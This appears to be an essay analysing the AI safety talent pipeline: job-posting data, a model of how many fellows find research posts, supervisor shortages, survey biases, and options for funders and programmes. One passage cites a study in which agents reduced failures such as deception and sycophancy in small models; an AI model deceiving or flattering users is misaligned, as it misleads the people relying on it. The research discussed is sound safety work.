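The best source on job openings is Żurek's *What 3,654 Job Postings Tell Us About Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026), which covers three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Research was among the main skills for 1,571 of these jobs, or about 520 a year. Organisations fill other jobs without advertising, and the current rate is probably above the three-year average because the field has grown. But some advertised jobs go to people already in the field. When a researcher moves between safety organisations, the first employer may advertise the vacancy, so two advertisements lead to one new entrant.

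Few of these jobs seem to suit beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined the 69 jobs open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6 per cent) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small, and most of the other titles did not indicate seniority. Entry-level jobs were already uncommon in 2023 and 2024, when most AI jobs on 80,000 Hours' board were for people with one to nine years of experience, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*.

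### A simple model of the field

The number of researchers next year depends on how many stay and how many fellows find posts:

researchers next year = (share who stay × researchers now) + (share of fellows who find posts × fellows)

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers now | 2,000 | Assumed; above the 2025 count, at the low end of "a few thousand" |
| Share who stay each year | 90% | Assumed; Kwiek and Szymula's figures imply 91 to 93% a year over the first five years |
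| Fellowship places a year | 2,250 | Middle of Kairos and Constellation's estimate |
| People who fill them | 1,850 | Assumes the overlap in Clay's sample holds for all fellowships |
| Growth in researchers | 25% a year | Assumed; the 2025 analysis gives 21% for technical work and about 30% for other work |

There are fewer fellows than places because some people attend several programmes. If each of the 139 repeat fellows in Clay's sample did exactly two fellowships, the sample's 647 people filled 786 places. At that ratio, 2,250 places would go to about 1,850 people.

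With these inputs, 200 researchers leave each year and the field adds 500 posts, which makes 700 openings, enough for 38 per cent of the fellows. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the field. Its last column uses 80 per cent because roughly that share of alumni work in AI safety in both Clay's sample and MATS's own reports.

| Researchers now (assumed) | Fellows who find posts, no growth | Fellows who find posts, 25% growth | Growth needed for 80% to find posts |
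|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 19% | 138% a year |
| 2,000 | 11% | 38% | 64% a year |
| 3,000 | 16% | 57% | 39% a year |

Even a field of 3,000 would have to grow much faster than anyone has estimated to employ 80 per cent of fellows as researchers. Most fellowships therefore probably place a smaller share of their alumni in research than the published figures imply. Some alumni counted in those figures work in policy, journalism or other jobs that the model leaves out.

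The model fills every opening with a former fellow, which overstates how many fellows find posts. If 30 per cent of openings went to people who had never done a fellowship (also an assumed number), the share of fellows finding posts would fall from 38 to 26 per cent. Some fellows will return to their degrees, which reduces competition this year, but many of them will look for posts later.

If the number of openings stays at 700, training another 100 fellows adds no researchers. It lowers the share who find jobs from 38 to 36 per cent, though employers may end up with slightly better people. The extra fellows add to the field only if employers create jobs for them or the fellows create jobs themselves. Żurek guesses that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year. If 20 new organisations each hired five researchers (both figures are assumptions), they would provide 100 of the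 700 openings.

### Why employers avoid juniors

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what kinds of people AI safety organisations need. They described many talented juniors entering the field but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so money alone does not let an organisation hire more. Employers therefore choose people who can work independently from the start. A few larger organisations had room to supervise more staff but could not get internal approval for the posts.

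Suppose, for illustration, that a mentor spends two hours a week with a fellow for 12 weeks, and a manager spends three hours a week with a new employee for 48 weeks. That is 24 hours for the fellow and 144 for the employee, so a researcher could mentor six fellows in the time it takes to supervise one new employee for a year. A difference like this would help explain how the field can train so many people it cannot employ.

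Employers most trust a reference from someone they know who has worked directly with the candidate, because the shortage leaves them without the capacity to supervise a poor hire. Ordinary academic references are less useful, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Several employers wanted mentors to rate every fellow on the same qualities, including independence, speed and the ability to choose good research questions.

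Employers disagreed about how long a trial should last. Some found three-month projects too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. These shorter trials could help employers choose whom to hire, but would give newcomers even less time to learn.

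Teichman describes the results as impressions from interviews, not measurements. MATS chose the organisations, and because it provides fellows, it has an interest in showing that fellowships are an important route to hiring. The shortage of supervisors could explain why there are few entry-level jobs, but employers could also be avoiding juniors because experienced applicants are available. A funder could test these explanations by offering to pay for a junior's salary and a senior colleague's supervision time, and counting how many employers accept.

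### Researchers, generalists, founders and managers

Kairos and Constellation think that generalists are now harder to find than researchers. By generalists, they mean people who can run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants or start organisations. In their experience, a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research job may attract hundreds, of whom only zero to five meet the main requirements. They also believe that additional researchers now contribute less than before, especially those outside the top 10 per cent. Their evidence comes from hiring, running programmes and speaking to about 30 senior leaders, and they presented it when announcing a three-month residency for generalists.

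The job advertisements do not show which skills are in short supply. Research was a main skill in 43 per cent of them, management in 14 per cent and operations in at most 19 per cent. But a field can need many researchers and already have enough of them, while struggling to fill a few management posts. Measuring a shortage would require data on how many qualified people apply for each job and how long it stays empty. Among the 349 leadership jobs in Żurek's data, 52 per cent listed management as a main skill and only 9 per cent listed research, which suggests that training more researchers is an indirect way to produce leaders.

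Whether generalists are scarce also depends on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation accept that organisations can hire lawyers and accountants from outside the field, but say that programme managers need commitment to AI safety and a good understanding of it. Żurek similarly wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. A commenter replied that environmental, labour and health movements employ tens of thousands of people to do this kind of work. If these people could learn enough about AI safety in a few months, a short course for experienced managers would ease the shortage faster than training graduates, but nobody seems to have tested this.

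In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that fellow applications were growing by 80 per cent a year and mentor applications by 120 per cent, while the number of people working in research was growing by only 25 per cent. He thinks more founders would close this gap by starting new organisations and training programmes. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders. However, Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and new organisations also need experienced staff. If a founder would otherwise have supervised juniors elsewhere, some of the jobs the new organisation creates replace jobs that would have existed anyway.

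These views are compatible, because a founder, a research manager and an experienced programme director can each create openings for other people. Żurek notes that a good research manager need not be an outstanding researcher. Such managers could take over planning, feedback and day-to-day problems, leaving senior scientists to judge the research itself.

### What successful people remember

Past recruitment efforts have had large effects on careers, according to Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, whose team funds many of these programmes, including MATS. The evidence includes two surveys of people doing, or likely to do, work that Coefficient Giving considers important for preventing global catastrophes. In the 2023 survey, 60 per cent of 329 respondents named something the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers.

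Coefficient Giving ran the 2020 survey under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Staff and advisers chose people to survey whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and some advisers worked for organisations that the survey covered. Open Philanthropy paid each respondent $200 and received 217 replies from 242 invitations. With a response rate of about 90%, missing replies are a much smaller problem than in most alumni surveys.

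Respondents listed whatever had increased their expected positive impact compared with people of similar ability and background, then chose up to four main factors. They separately rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy told respondents not to worry about whether something else would have had the same effect while they were listing factors, and asked about that later. The published rankings therefore show what people considered important, which may differ from what changed their careers.

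Rose acknowledges in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the 2020 results are "primarily data about success stories". Suppose 1,000 students are interested in AI risk and half of them join a university group. If 60 members and 60 non-members later enter the field, the group has had no effect. But if half of the successful members name it as a major influence, 30 of the 120 entrants, or 25 per cent, will credit the group. The same share credited university groups in the 2023 survey.

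People also tend to build a story around what they remember, and may give too much credit to the event just before a job. Respondents to the 2020 survey were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the programmes and might one day fund the respondents themselves. Neither problem means the programmes had no effect. One of Bergal's colleagues said that he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship had started his career much sooner. That benefit is plausible, but it is worth less than a career that would not otherwise have happened.

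The surveys also provide little evidence about research fellowships. In 2023, 82 respondents named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, but only six named MATS, which was still new and had few alumni. The results are stronger evidence for introducing people to the field and putting them in touch with others than for a few months of supervised research.

### Fears of growing too fast

In 2023 MATS answered critics who thought the field was recruiting too quickly. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* accepts that there might be too few jobs for alumni, but notes that three alumni had already started teams or organisations that could hire others. It also counts people who return to universities or industry as successes if they do more relevant work or gain skills for a later job in alignment. Counting them as successes may be right in some cases, but it makes a shortage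 of jobs harder to detect in the results.

Critics also feared that programmes would train people who went on to make AI more powerful. MATS estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical researchers working on capabilities. By that estimate, a cohort that added five capabilities researchers would do no net harm if it also added one safety researcher. But the ratio is a guess, and nobody has measured how many safety researchers the programmes add.

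The most detailed dispute is about the quality of researchers. Kidd argues that programmes and funders can keep standards high by rejecting weaker applicants, and that a larger field would achieve more even if the average researcher were slightly worse. A commenter with long experience assessing grants replied that rejection becomes less reliable as a field grows, because more people learn to imitate what selectors look for. The commenter also thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse at reasoning about AI risks.

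Kidd answered that MATS had become more selective, with its acceptance rate falling from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. But a low acceptance rate shows only that many people applied. The commenter suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now cared mainly about machine-learning skill. Kidd largely agreed but thought the change was good. So they disagree mainly about what a safety researcher needs to know.

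MATS could test part of this by comparing ratings from mentors who taught in both early and recent cohorts, and by asking outside judges to assess old and new projects without knowing their dates. These tests would not address the worry about jobs, since universities in the 1960s produced too many physicists for the jobs available without needing to lower their standards.

### Whether automated research makes junior training less useful

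Many junior researchers start by running experiments that someone senior has planned, and AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small AI models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. When a problem has a clear measure of success, an employer may gain more from running agents than from hiring a junior researcher to try out ideas.

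Choosing which research to do seems harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, the model's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, so it may have done little better than guessing. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree about which proposal is better.

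The employers Teichman interviewed expected a similar division of work. They thought demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical tasks would fall within two to five years, while judgement and the ability to direct AI systems would become more valuable. Some said senior engineers already gained more from AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, whereas juniors often accepted it. Teichman sees this as a change from the earlier interviews by yams, Jones and colleagues (2024). Employers still want people who can run experiments quickly, but now expect AI to replace much of that skill.

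If juniors lose this work, they may lose the usual way of learning judgement, because researchers learn which ideas are promising partly by trying many that fail. An organisation that replaces all its juniors with agents will save supervision time now but may have nobody to succeed its senior staff. Each organisation also has a reason to let others do the training, since juniors can leave as soon as they become useful.

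How much this matters depends on how soon AI can make these judgements. Suppose a senior researcher spends a tenth of their time for two years training a junior, or 0.2 years in total, and one junior in four then becomes as good as a senior researcher. If AI takes over all such work after two years, the field loses the 0.2 years. If AI takes over after six years, the field gains an average of one year of senior work per junior (four years × 1/4). Training is then worth the supervisor's time if the chance that AI takes six years rather than two is above 20 per cent. These numbers are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out salaries and anything the junior produces during training.

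Automation therefore weakens the case for teaching newcomers mainly to carry out a mentor's plan, but there is still a case for training them. Fellows could practise choosing between proposals, predicting which experiments will work and finding errors in research by AI agents. Gilmore and colleagues' finding about students who chose their own research question weakly supports this idea, but nobody has shown that such practice teaches good judgement in twelve weeks.

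### Choices for funders

With the same budget, funders could support half as many fellows for twice as long. In the model, that would still give about 925 fellows a year for 700 openings. The studies of programme length do not show that extra months keep more people in research, so the main argument for longer fellowships is that employers find three months too short to judge whether someone can work independently. It would make sense to extend places only for fellows whose mentors still cannot tell.

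Adding places to research fellowships for newcomers looks like the weakest use of new money. Funding places for people who already have a post, such as professors who want to change subject, looks better because the field doesn't have to create jobs for them. The phage course and the Russell Sage institutes followed this model, although neither had a comparison group. Programmes for experienced managers are also promising, but the evidence for them comes mostly from employers' opinions.

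Training 50 supervisors would make room for 100 juniors if each supervisor could take on two (an assumed number) and employers had the money to pay the juniors. The interviews support the claim that supervisors are scarce, and Waldinger's study of German mathematicians supports putting newcomers among good researchers. Neither shows that a course can turn a competent researcher into a good supervisor. Programmes could start by having former fellows supervise one or two people each, paired with an experienced mentor. If too many volunteered, a lottery could decide who went first, and evaluators could compare how juniors progressed under those who went first and those who waited.

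Funders could pay for fellows' next jobs. If each junior post cost $200,000 a year, including salary, overheads and a share of a supervisor's time, 100 posts would cost $20 million a year. For comparison, Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The evidence for this option is indirect. Several of the better-studied programmes seem to have worked mainly by getting people into the next stage of their career. Funders should aim these posts at good fellows who have no comparable offer, since many unsuccessful applicants for the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships probably found other money. They should also commit for long enough that the posts do not all end at once, as many physics jobs did around 1970.

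A funder with more good candidates than posts could assign the posts by lottery, which would separate the effect of the next job from the effect of the training.

### Choices for programmes and applicants

Programmes could also admit some fellows by lottery. Mentors would first name everyone they would be happy to take, and the lottery would decide only between those they considered about equally good. The evidence that selectors cannot reliably rank strong applicants comes from MATS, which predicted mentors' ratings only weakly, and from the study of American medical and doctoral programmes. Both sources cover only people who got in, so they support a lottery near the admission line and not among all applicants.

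One programme would need years to learn much from a lottery among near-equal applicants, but 20 programmes could do so quickly. If each randomly selected 20 fellows from 40 such applicants, there would be 400 people selected and 400 rejected. That would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share who later work in the field. The lotteries would fill fewer than a fifth of all places. Evaluators would need to track the rejected applicants across programmes.

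Sharing applications would cost even less. Żurek suggests letting applicants who narrowly miss a place at one programme go straight to interviews at another. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct people to other opportunities. Since some programmes have empty places, sharing applications could add fellows without new spending, though they would still face the same shortage of jobs.

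One rejection is weak evidence that an applicant is unsuited to research. Someone who made ten applications, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of success, would have a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one place. The real chance varies a lot between people, because programmes look for similar things and an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the next.

Applicants choosing between fellowships should probably give more weight to the mentor than to the programme's name, since employers say they rely on references from researchers they know. Applicants may also want to ask what happened to everyone in an earlier cohort, including those who did not answer the alumni survey. People with experience in information security or management may not need a research fellowship. Information security was a main skill in 49 per cent of the jobs that Żurek found at AI companies,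 and research in 37 per cent.

A junior who cannot find a supervised post in AI safety could spend a few years in an ordinary engineering or research job. Teichman's interviewees said that putting safety methods into AI companies' products requires skills that people usually learn through years in industry. But people who leave might never come back, and no programme has published figures on how many return.
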